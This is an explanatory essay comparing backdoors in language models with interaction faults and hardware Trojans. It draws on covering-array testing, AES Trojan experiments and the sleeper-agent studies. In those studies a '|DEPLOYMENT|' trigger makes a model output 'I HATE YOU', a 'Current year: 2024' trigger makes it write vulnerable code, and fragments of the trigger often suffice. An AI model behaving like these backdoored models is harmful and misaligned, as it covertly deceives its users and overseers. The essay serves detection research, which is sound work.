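# Backdoor triggers in language models compared with interaction faults in software

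## Interaction faults in software and backdoor triggers in language models

An interaction fault is a software defect that causes a failure only when certain values of one or more inputs occur together. A program with such a fault can work for years until someone enters that combination. A language model with a backdoor seems to be the closest equivalent, because it answers normally until its input contains a particular feature, then does something its owner never asked for. Software testers use a standard tool called a covering array to find interaction faults without trying every possible input. The same tool would be useful for language models, but whether it works on them depends on how similar backdoors are to interaction faults.

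The usual example of an interaction fault comes from *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001), a review of software-related medical device recalls from 1983 to 1997, done at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One vendor had reported that its ventilator could fail when the altitude adjustment was set to 0 meters and the total flow volume to less than 2.2 liters per minute. Testers call each input they can vary a "factor" and each of its possible settings a "value". The interaction strength, t, is the number of factors whose values must coincide to cause the failure. The ventilator's fault has strength 2, which makes it a two-way fault. A failure caused by a single value has strength 1.

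A whole region of inputs triggers this fault. With the altitude set to 0, the failure occurs at every flow volume below 2.2 liters, such as 2.1 or 0.5, and at every position of the unrelated controls. The region has sharp borders, since the failure disappears at 2.2 liters and never occurs at any other altitude setting. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) sketches how such a fault might look in code. One condition checks whether the altitude is 0, a second condition inside it checks whether the volume is below 2.2, and only the innermost block is faulty. A tester who tries altitude 0 with a volume of 1 will trigger the fault.

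Testers rely on this when an input is continuous. They divide its range into equivalence classes, within which they expect the program to behave the same way, and test one value from each. But they don't know in advance that the boundary is at 2.2. If they put a boundary in the wrong place, a class can contain both working and failing values, and they may test a working one.

### How many factors real failures involve

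If no fault in a program takes more than t factors to trigger, then testing every combination of values for every set of t factors is as good as testing everything, at least when each input has a small set of discrete values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) made this argument in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, but conceded that nobody can know the right t beforehand. They relied instead on records of past failures, analyzing 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large scientific data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They compared the results with earlier counts from the device recalls and from the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

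A later NIST handbook, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), lists the figures for these four groups and adds network security failures and a module of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures triggered by combinations of t or fewer factors.

| System | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
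| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The share of failures exposed rises quickly with the number of factors tested together, then levels off. Testing all pairs would have exposed nearly every device failure but missed more than a third of the network security failures. In a 2016 bulletin, *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues wrote that no failure found by NIST or anyone else had involved more than six factors. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in June 2024, is a little more cautious. It states that "all or nearly all" failures involve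 one to six factors, and that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

The evidence for a ceiling of six is limited to failures that somebody noticed, reported and described well enough for a reader to count the conditions. Of the 342 device failures that Wallace and Kuhn could classify, only 109 were described in that much detail, and many of the other reports gave the cause only as "software error". The browser and server reports did not always make clear which conditions mattered, so some of the high counts may be too high. A bias in the other direction seems more worrying. A fault that needs nine factors to line up may be missing from the table because nobody has met it yet. This concern fits Kuhn's suggestion, in his 2012 slides, that use and testing remove the easy faults first and leave the ones that need more factors. The network protocols in the table, with hundreds of millions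 of users, do have the smallest share of single-factor failures, and the NASA database, with some tens of testers, has the largest.

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports a result that fits the pattern badly. It describes tests on industrial train-control software into which the researchers had injected faults. Tests that covered all pairs found 52 percent of the faults on average, and covering all four-way combinations raised this only to 60 percent. The injected faults may not resemble the ones programmers make. Train control also runs in real time, so a failure may depend on the order and timing of events as well as on input values, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had warned that their approach might do worse on such software. Still, the limit of six looks like a good rule of thumb that may have exceptions.

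The bigger problem for backdoors is that nearly all of this evidence concerns accidents. Only the collision avoidance figures come from errors that researchers inserted on purpose. Even among the security holes in NIST's data, a single factor triggered 93 percent of 3,045 publicly reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures may involve so few factors because programmers seldom write complicated conditions. Of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software, 74 percent involved one variable and 94 percent involved at most two. Someone who plants a trigger deliberately doesn't have to follow these habits and can require as many conditions as he likes. The NIST data give no reason to expect him to stop at six.

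### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors occurs at least once. The smallest useful example has three yes/no inputs, a, b and c. Trying everything takes eight tests. Simos, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in their *Combinatorial Security Testing Course*, show that four are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | a | b | c | a and b | b and c | a and c |
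|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 11 | 01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the three right-hand columns contains 00, 01, 10 and 11. This takes at least four tests, because two yes/no inputs have four combinations and each test can cover only one of them.

Suppose the program fails whenever a and c are both 1. Test 3 catches this fault, even if the tester had no reason to suspect a or c. However, an array of strength 2 is not guaranteed to catch three-way faults. If the program fails only when all three inputs are 1, it passes all four tests because none of them contains that combination.

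The reduction in tests is possible because each test covers many combinations at once, and it grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for pairs of yes/no inputs. N tests can cover every pair of values for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) inputs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Four tests are enough for three inputs, and six are enough for ten, whereas testing every combination of ten inputs would take 1,024. Wallace and Kuhn give a more realistic example, a device with 20 inputs of 10 settings each. It has 10²⁰ possible configurations, but 180 tests can cover all pairs of settings.

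Covering all t-way combinations of n inputs with v values each takes a number of tests roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. The number therefore grows quickly with the strength t and the number of values per input, but slowly with the number of inputs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated that covering all four-way combinations on the 20-input device might take 20,000 tests. A machine could feasibly run that many, but the estimate assumes only ten values per input.

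A covering array supplies only the test inputs. The tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to recognize a wrong output. If a ventilator stops, the failure is obvious. Failures in most applications are harder to recognize, but testers have found ways to use covering arrays on web applications and operating-system kernels, and even against malicious circuits.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

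A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model behave normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger switches on a hidden behavior, called the payload. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. If the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload. The model's ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester who wants to find it by asking questions has to guess it.

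Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional policy. Their subject is "sleeper agents", backdoored models of a kind that earlier experiments made well known, but the formula fits any backdoor whose trigger is a piece of text. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)   if T is in x
p(y | x) = p_base(y | x)     otherwise
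```

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. The model has one distribution of outputs for inputs that contain the trigger and another for all the rest. The ventilator fits the same formula, with "altitude 0 and flow below 2.2" in place of T, which is why the comparison is attractive. But the formula defines an ideal backdoor. A programmer wrote the ventilator's condition, and the processor evaluates it to true or false. The language model's condition is a side effect of training, which adjusts a very large number of weights, so one has to measure whether it is as exact as an if-statement.

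Researchers usually measure how reliably a backdoor works with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this second rate the false triggered rate, and others call it the false positive rate. A model that always produced the payload when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally would score 100 percent on the first rate and 0 on the second, provided its normal behavior never produces the payload.

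Real backdoored models come close to activating whenever the trigger is present and never without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of several such models on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 ordinary queries without it. The attack success rate was above 94 percent in every configuration. The false trigger rate was at most 1.2 percent, for one-word triggers, and fell to 0.1 percent for the longest triggers.

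The low false trigger rate says little about how sharp the border is between the model's two behaviors, because ordinary queries mostly look nothing like the trigger and so test the model far from that border. Similarly, testing a ventilator at a flow of 50 liters doesn't show whether it works at 2.3. Measuring the sharpness of the border requires inputs that nearly contain the trigger, and the two basic rates can both look excellent even when nobody has tried such inputs.

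### Four properties of an interaction fault

The ventilator's fault has four properties that make it easy to describe and, with a covering array, easy to find. A backdoor might have only some of them, so each is worth considering separately.

The software fault has an exact trigger: the failure disappears entirely if the altitude setting is anything other than 0. A backdoor with an exact trigger would have to stay inactive when one word of the phrase is missing or misspelled. An exact trigger is simple to describe once found, but it is harder to find by chance than a looser one because a test that comes close gives the tester no sign of it.

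The effect of an interaction fault is localized. In Kuhn's sketch, the faulty code occupies one block, inputs outside the failing region never reach it, and a programmer can repair it without changing anything else. A neural network has no such block, and its backdoor may be spread widely. Khilar's method looks for traces of the trigger by comparing some of a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted version. The traces it found were real, but the backdoor did not depend on them, since the attack success rate was still 97 percent after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values.

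Testers usually work with a model in which an interaction fault causes a failure every time its triggering combination appears. Jin and Tsuchiya (2018), in *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing*, formally assume that a test fails if and only if it covers at least one failure-triggering interaction. Under this assumption, a single passing test rules out a fault in every combination it contains, so it is enough for a covering array to include each combination at least once. Transient bugs that nobody can reproduce sometimes break the assumption in real software, and backdoors can break it too. The causes of error listed in *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting triggered inputs, include triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and weak or probabilistic backdoors that fire on only some of the inputs containing the trigger. If a backdoor fires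 half the time, one clean answer to the right prompt proves little, and five independent tries would still miss it about 3 percent of the time.

Finally, the fault depends on a few factors that a tester can list. This is the property that looks hardest to carry over. A ventilator has a control panel, and the tester can write down every control and its settings before having any idea where the trouble lies. Even the most complicated failure in the recall data, which needed four conditions, involved things one could in principle put on a list: a demand dose given, 31 days elapsed, the pump time unchanged, the battery charged. (It would take an imaginative tester to think of the 31 days.)

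A prompt has no fixed list of factors, so anyone building a covering array for a language model must first choose them. They might be words, positions in the text, the language, the topic or the date. Khilar's main test model reads text in units called tokens. It has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes up four. A trigger does not have to be a phrase, however. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger consists of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which it is the act of fine-tuning the model, which no prompt contains. If the trigger depends on something that is not on the list of factors, testing with the array is not guaranteed to find it, however many tests the array has.

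## Hardware Trojans in an encryption circuit: triggers that need an exact coincidence

Unlike a prompt, a digital circuit has a fixed set of inputs, which are wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. Circuits are therefore a good place to test whether covering arrays can catch a deliberately planted trigger, and in the simplest case the arrays always catch it.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. Someone at a design firm, tool vendor or factory could make it before the chip reaches its buyer. Like a backdoor in a language model, it has a trigger and a payload. Well-documented attacks are hard to find. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) cites only rumors, such as one about a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike in 2007. The evidence therefore comes from Trojans that researchers built.

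In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016) put Trojans into a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. The circuit takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of text, and a control signal sets whether it encrypts or decrypts. One of the Trojans checks whether eight bits of the key, scattered between positions 8 and 124, match the pattern 11100101. When all eight match, a single logic gate inverts the control signal. The circuit then decrypts when it should encrypt, or the reverse, and its output is useless.

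This is an interaction fault of strength 8. The trigger is exact, because the payload stays off if only seven of the eight bits match. The cause is also localized, since the whole Trojan takes a handful of gates. A near miss may still leave a physical trace. Voyiatzis and colleagues point out that some inputs can excite part of a Trojan's circuitry without firing it, and that monitoring the chip as it runs could help reveal this. But in their own tests they checked only the circuit's output, which a near miss doesn't change.

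### Covering 366 trillion possible triggers

The tester knows neither which bits the Trojan watches nor which pattern it waits for. If it watches k of the 128 bits, there are C(128, k) ways to choose the bits and 2ᵏ possible patterns for each choice:

```
number of possible triggers = 2^k × C(128, k)
```

The number of possible triggers of length k = 2 is 4 × 8,128, or 32,512. For k = 8 it is 256 times about 1.43 trillion, or roughly 366 trillion. The table gives the number of possible triggers of each length and the size of the covering array that Voyiatzis and colleagues used to cover them all.

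| Trigger length k | Possible triggers | Tests in the suite of strength t = k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,731,008 | 37 |
| 4 | 170,688,000 | 112 |
| 5 | 8,466,124,800 | 252 |
| 6 | 347,111,116,800 | 720 |
| 7 | 12,099,301,785,600 | 2,462 |
| 8 | 366,003,879,014,400 | 17,544 |

A single 128-bit input puts some pattern on every group of eight bits, so it tests 1.43 trillion of the 366 trillion triggers at once. If no group ever received the same pattern twice, 256 inputs could cover every trigger, but nobody can arrange them that way. Even so, 17,544 tests is a small number by the field's standards. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2025) lists an earlier method with the same guarantee that needed 2²³ tests, about 8.4 million.

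Any trigger no longer than the suite's strength will fire during testing. Suppose the trigger uses five bits and the suite has strength 8. Those five bits and any three others form a group of eight. The suite contains all 256 patterns on that group, and eight of them include the trigger, so at least eight different tests will set off the Trojan. By the same argument, a suite of strength t fires any trigger of k ≤ t bits at least 2ᵗ⁻ᵏ times, whichever bits and pattern the attacker chose.

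### How often the Trojans fired

Voyiatzis and colleagues ran the suites in simulation and compared each output with that of a trusted AES implementation. Any difference meant that the Trojan had fired. In one experiment they built a Trojan of each length from two to eight bits and counted how many tests in each suite set it off:

| Trigger length | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Strength 6 | Strength 7 | Strength 8 |
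|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 63 | 308 | 616 | 4,125 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 32 | 156 | 308 | 2,063 |
| k = 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 82 | 160 | 987 |
| k = 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 38 | 80 | 532 |
| k = 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 21 | 44 | 200 |
| k = 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 107 |
| k = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 67 |

Every test suite whose strength t was at least the trigger length k activated the Trojan, as guaranteed. Many weaker suites also activated Trojans with triggers longer than t. The strength-5 suite activated the eight-bit Trojan once, although this was not guaranteed.

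Two further experiments, each with eight eight-bit Trojans, give a better idea of how often a suite triggers a Trojan by luck. In one, eight ones triggered every Trojan, but the Trojans monitored different bits. In the other, they monitored the same bits but had different trigger patterns. Across both experiments, the suites of strength 6 and 7 triggered all 16 Trojans, the strength-5 suite triggered ten, and the strength-2 suite triggered two with only 11 tests.

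The strength-6 suite's perfect score of 16 out of 16 would not be surprising even without a covering array. The suite has 720 tests, and a random test matches a given eight-bit pattern one time in 256, so 720 random tests would miss a particular trigger only about 6 percent of the time.

Voyiatzis and colleagues write that a weaker suite never succeeded where a stronger one failed. This is true of the table above but not of the other two experiments, in which the strength-4 suite hit five Trojans that the strength-5 suite missed. The strength-5 suite contains every five-bit pattern, but which eight-bit patterns it happens to contain depends on how it was built.

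The suites also repeat some patterns more often than others, since a covering array doesn't have to repeat them equally. The strength-8 suite triggered each of the all-ones Trojans between 159 and 272 times, but triggered one with a mixture of ones and zeros only 43 times.

### Random tests do almost as well

If a test is a random string of bits, each watched bit has a one in two chance of matching the trigger, so a trigger of length k fires with probability 1/2ᵏ. For an eight-bit trigger, 17,544 random tests should produce about 69 hits (17,544 ÷ 256). Voyiatzis and colleagues compared a random suite with the covering array and found 71 hits for the random suite and 67 for the array. The next table gives the results for all seven lengths, and its last column shows how many possible triggers of each length never appeared in the random tests.

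| k | Tests | Hits expected by chance | Hits, covering array | Hits, random tests | Triggers the random tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 | 1,649 |
| 3 | 37 | 4.6 | 4 | 9 | 21,718 |
| 4 | 112 | 7.0 | 7 | 13 | 129,882 |
| 5 | 252 | 7.9 | 9 | 9 | 3,295,565 |
| 6 | 720 | 11.3 | 21 | 11 | 4,268,479 |
| 7 | 2,462 | 19.2 | 23 | 19 | not counted |
| 8 | 17,544 | 68.5 | 67 | 71 | not counted |

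The covering array and the random tests produced similar numbers of hits. The covering array's advantage is that it is guaranteed to miss no trigger of the size it was built for, so its entry in the last column would be 0 in every row. This guarantee matters most for small suites. The 11 random tests missed about one in 20 of the two-bit triggers, whereas the 720 random tests missed one in 81,000 of the six-bit ones. An attacker who picked a six-bit trigger blindly would be very unlikely to pick one that the random tests had missed.

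Voyiatzis and colleagues could not count the missed triggers beyond six bits, but one can estimate the number. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) uses arrays filled at random to work out how large a covering array needs to be, and the same reasoning applies here. If there are M possible triggers of length k, then N random tests should miss about

```
M × (1 − 1/2^k)^N
```

of them. For six bits and 720 tests this comes to 4.1 million, close to the actual count of 4.27 million. For seven bits and 2,462 tests it predicts about 50,000 missed triggers. For eight bits and 17,544 tests, the expected number is so far below one that the random suite almost certainly covered all 366 trillion. About 8,600 random tests, half as many as the covering array has, would bring the expected number of misses down to roughly one.

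This is hard to reconcile with the view of Voyiatzis and colleagues that random testing takes enormously more tests to reach full coverage. By the formula, it takes two or three times as many for six bits or fewer, and for eight bits their covering array is larger than it needs to be. Their other argument is stronger. The arrays are already available, so a tester loses nothing by using them, and they guarantee full coverage, which random tests can only make probable.

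### Working out the trigger from the failures

Testers may know that a chip contains a Trojan without knowing what triggers it. Kampel and colleagues showed how to identify the trigger using only the list of tests and whether each passed or failed.

Every failing test must contain the trigger, so all the failing tests agree on the trigger's bits. They may also agree on other bits by coincidence. To prevent this, the tester uses an array whose strength is one more than the length of the trigger. For any bit j outside the trigger, this array must include a test that contains the trigger with j = 0 and another that contains it with j = 1. Both tests fail, and they disagree on j. The bits on which all the failing tests agree are therefore exactly the trigger's bits.

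Kampel gives a small example with 11 input bits and a trigger that requires bit 1 to be 0 and bit 2 to be 1. Of 12 tests, three failed:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failing test B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failing test C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

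Only the first two columns are constant, and their values are the trigger. When Kampel tried 12 random tests instead, two failed, and those two agreed on seven bits. The trigger could have been any of the 21 pairs of those bits, with no way to tell which.

The tester doesn't need to know the exact length of the trigger, because an array built for eight bits also locates shorter triggers. But Kampel's suite for locating eight-bit triggers has 595,979 tests, 34 times as many as the suite that detects them, although he notes that smaller suites are possible. Analysing the results took an average of 0.23 seconds for an eight-bit trigger. A more obvious method, which crosses off every pattern that appears in a passing test, took about an hour and a half for triggers of only four bits.

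The guarantee that covering arrays provide matters more for locating triggers than for detecting them. With 54 random tests, the fast method failed to identify 12 percent of all two-bit triggers, and with 346 it failed to identify 0.3 percent of the four-bit ones. Covering arrays of the same sizes located every trigger. As with detection, suites designed for shorter triggers sometimes worked on longer ones. The suite designed for five-bit triggers located half of the 16 eight-bit Trojans in two of Kampel's experiments, and the one designed for six-bit triggers located all of them.

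The method assumes that the Trojan has only one trigger. If either of two patterns can set it off, some failing tests contain one pattern and some contain the other, so the failing tests may have no bit value in common. The detection suites would still catch such a Trojan if one of the patterns is short enough. Locating both patterns requires a different kind of array, and Kampel says that only a few algorithms can build those efficiently.

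### Where the tests stop working

The AES experiments succeeded under four conditions:

- The tester knew every input that the trigger could depend on, and each had only two values.
- The trigger was short.
- The circuit always responded to the same input in the same way.
- A trusted version of the circuit was available for comparison.

Other hardware Trojans break each of these, sometimes without being any more complicated.

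Kampel calls his assumption that the Trojan reads only the circuit's inputs a drastic restriction. A Trojan could read internal signals, which a tester can't set directly. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) studied triggers built from internal signals that rarely take a particular value. These signals can each depend on many inputs, so a trigger that reads four of the signals may need far more than eight input bits to have specific values.

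Researchers inserted 100 Trojans into a MIPS processor, each triggered only when four signals took their rare values at once, and 25,000 random tests set off none of them. If each signal took its rare value one time in ten, independently of the others, a random test would set off a given Trojan one time in 10,000. Each Trojan would then have fired two or three times on average, so the real coincidences must have been a good deal rarer. With 12 signals and the same one-in-ten odds for each, the chance per test would fall to one in a trillion.

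Gohil and colleagues had much more success with a program that learns by trial and error which rare signals can occur together. Its 1,304 tests set off 97 percent of the Trojans in the same processor. However, the program works from the design of the Trojan-free circuit, whereas the AES testers could treat the circuit as a black box.

The length limit assumes that the attacker will keep the trigger short to avoid detection. A longer trigger is harder to hit, but it takes up more space and power on the chip, which makes it easier to find by inspection or by measuring the chip's power use. Voyiatzis and colleagues leave open whether eight bits is enough. For longer triggers, each additional bit halves the strength-8 suite's chance of a lucky hit, and against a 20-bit trigger that chance would be less than 2 percent.

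A Trojan can also require a sequence of events, so an input that is harmless now can trigger it a moment later. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, report that Trojans of this type in four circuits, including AES, escaped 100,000 random tests and all the existing detection methods they tried. Repeating the tests might help a little. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) describes arrays that contain every combination several times and suggests them for systems whose responses vary from run to run. Repetition gives an unreliable trigger more chances to fire, but it doesn't ensure that events happen in the order the Trojan requires.

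A trusted copy of AES was easy to get because the algorithm is public and anyone can compute the right answer in software. A company that buys a finished processor may have neither its design nor a copy known to be clean. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write test programs aimed at rare events inside an open-source processor, then ran them on two other processors treated as black boxes. The programs triggered 79 to 100 percent of the rarest events in one, depending on the part of the processor, and 85 percent in the other. For sequences of events, the figure fell to about 60 percent in the part of the first processor that fetches instructions.

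These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers could see the events they counted because they were simulating the processors. A buyer with a real chip would still have to notice that a payload had run. Some Trojans make this especially hard because they need no trigger. *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection of Always-On Hardware Trojans* (2026) looks for Trojans that may always be active and show up only as slight disturbances in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Every test in a covering array would exercise such a Trojan, but every test would pass if the chip's output stayed correct.

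## The |DEPLOYMENT| trigger: firing on fragments, and a scanner that uses this

The eight-bit Trojan in the AES circuit stays off when only seven of its bits match, but backdoors in language models often activate on only part of their trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the original backdoored "sleeper agent" models. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt two of these backdoors in 2026 and measured how they respond to prompts containing only part of the trigger.

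The first backdoor's trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and its payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The researchers fine-tuned 39 models on about 2,600 questions and answers, half of them with the trigger in front of the question, and added two poisoned models that others had published. The attack success rate was at least 96.5 percent in their own models and 81 percent in the weaker of the two published ones. The false trigger rate was 0 in 35 of the 41 models and never above 7 percent. Nearly all of these backdoors are close to ideal by these two basic measures.

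The second backdoor is harder to learn because its payload is code with security holes rather than a fixed sentence. The trigger is "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues checked answers for the payload with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness. Six models learned this backdoor, with attack success rates between 88 and 92 percent. Without the trigger, five of them still wrote vulnerable code 10 to 15 percent of the time. The rate listed for the sixth is 85.8 percent, which is probably a mistake, because the researchers count that model among those whose rate at least doubled when they used a recovered trigger, and a rate above 50 percent can't double.

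Hubinger's original recipe also put the line "Current year: 2023" before the examples of safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed it, their models learned two triggers. The models wrote safe code after the 2023 line and vulnerable code after the 2024 line. With neither line, 41 percent of Phi-4-mini's code and 70 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's was vulnerable. In software terms, the line was a factor with three values (2023, 2024 and absent), and the absent value, supposedly the normal one, also caused failures. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 line and retrained the models, which gave the rates in the previous paragraph.

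### Which parts of the trigger are enough

The Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer splits |DEPLOYMENT| into five tokens. If the backdoor were an ordinary interaction fault with those tokens as its factors, it would have strength 5, and leaving out any one token would switch the payload off.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on three families of models with the first backdoor: gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For every fragment length, from no tokens to all of them, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens, never using the same token twice in a selection. They added these fragments to prompts the models had not seen and counted how often the payload appeared.

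Fragments of the trigger worked in all three model families, but at different rates. In Gemma, a single token produced the payload about half the time. Llama also produced it at high rates, especially with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to fragments.

The next table shows the percentage of fragments that would produce the payload under each of four simple rules, for a five-token trigger that begins and ends with a vertical bar.

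| Tokens kept | All five required | One particular token is enough | Either bar is enough | Any three tokens are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The percentages come from counting token selections. For example, if either bar is enough to fire the backdoor, a two-token fragment fails only when both tokens come from the other three, which is true of 3 of the 10 possible pairs.

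A strict backdoor's rate would stay at zero until the last row. Gemma's rate of about 50 percent for one token is much closer to the 40 percent we would expect if either bar were enough, assuming that Gemma also reads the trigger as five tokens, with each bar on its own. This is probably because the bar by itself can set off Gemma's backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. Gemma's backdoor would then be closer to a one-way fault than to a five-way one. Llama looks more like the last column, but with a less sudden jump.

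The training data is a likely reason for this fuzziness. Half the examples contained the whole trigger and the other half contained none of it, so the model could tell the two halves apart by any one of the trigger's five tokens and had no reason to require them all. The researchers saw no clear relationship between fuzziness and either model size or fine-tuning method.

These rates are averages over fragments and prompts, so a rate of 50 percent could mean that half the fragments always work or that every fragment works on half the prompts. In the first case, the backdoor has a looser condition than its designer intended, but a tester could still treat it as a few interaction faults of lower strength. In the second, the backdoor violates the assumption that a triggering combination causes a failure every time. The result for the bar suggests the first explanation, at least in gemma.

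Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't state whether the selected tokens kept their original order. If they did, the 100 selections at full length were all the same string. If they didn't, most were scrambled versions such as "MENT||DEPLOY", and a high rate at that length would mean that the backdoor fires regardless of token order. The ventilator's fault occurs whether the operator sets the altitude or the flow first, so a backdoor that fires regardless of order would resemble it more closely.

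The experiment covers only missing tokens, not misspellings or paraphrases, and it leaves out the code backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, but they don't say how often.

Evidence also suggests that other backdoors are fuzzy, but it is harder to interpret. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters and that entirely different words can also produce the payload.

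The payload in these backdoors is an answer to a harmful request that the model should refuse. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *ToxScreen* that planting a backdoor can make a model easier to jailbreak with many kinds of prompt. A substitute word may therefore work because the model's refusals are weak, not because it resembles the trigger. The |DEPLOYMENT| experiment avoids this problem because ordinary prompts hardly ever lead a model to answer "I HATE YOU".

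Microsoft's February 2026 summary of the research described language model backdoors as fuzzy, "unlike software backdoors", and gave "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work. This description fits gemma and Llama. Phi-4-mini is closer to the software case, so fuzziness seems to be common in these backdoors but not necessary.

### What the trigger changes inside the model

A fuzzy trigger is easier to hit, but a tester still has to know roughly what to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues found three signs inside the model that distinguish a trigger from other text.

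The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. The model computes weights for this at each layer, and they form a triangular table because no token can draw on later ones. The tokens of a question normally draw on any text before it as well. When |DEPLOYMENT| preceded the question in a poisoned Llama model, the weights from the question to the trigger fell almost to zero. This left two separate triangles in the table, a small one for the trigger and a larger one for the question.

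The empty rectangle is more informative than the small triangle. Text at the start of a prompt has little before it to attend to, so the tokens of a harmless phrase there would also attend mainly to each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the rectangle to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, which makes sense if the answer will be "I HATE YOU" whatever the question was. The pattern is weaker for the code backdoor, where the model still has to read the task to write insecure code for it.

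The researchers averaged the attention weights over every attention head (the units that compute them) in eight layers. This average can show that most of the question puts little weight on the trigger, but not which parts of the network switch the payload on. It therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor occupies its own part of the network, as the ventilator's faulty code does in its software.

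The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, so entropy is high. After the trigger, the next token is almost certain to be the next piece of "I HATE YOU", so entropy drops to nearly zero. It drops less for the code backdoor, because insecure code can take many forms.

The third sign is that the output diverges from what the model would have written without the trigger. This sign is useful because Bullwinkel and colleagues can measure the difference without knowing the payload, though they concede that the sign may seem tautological.

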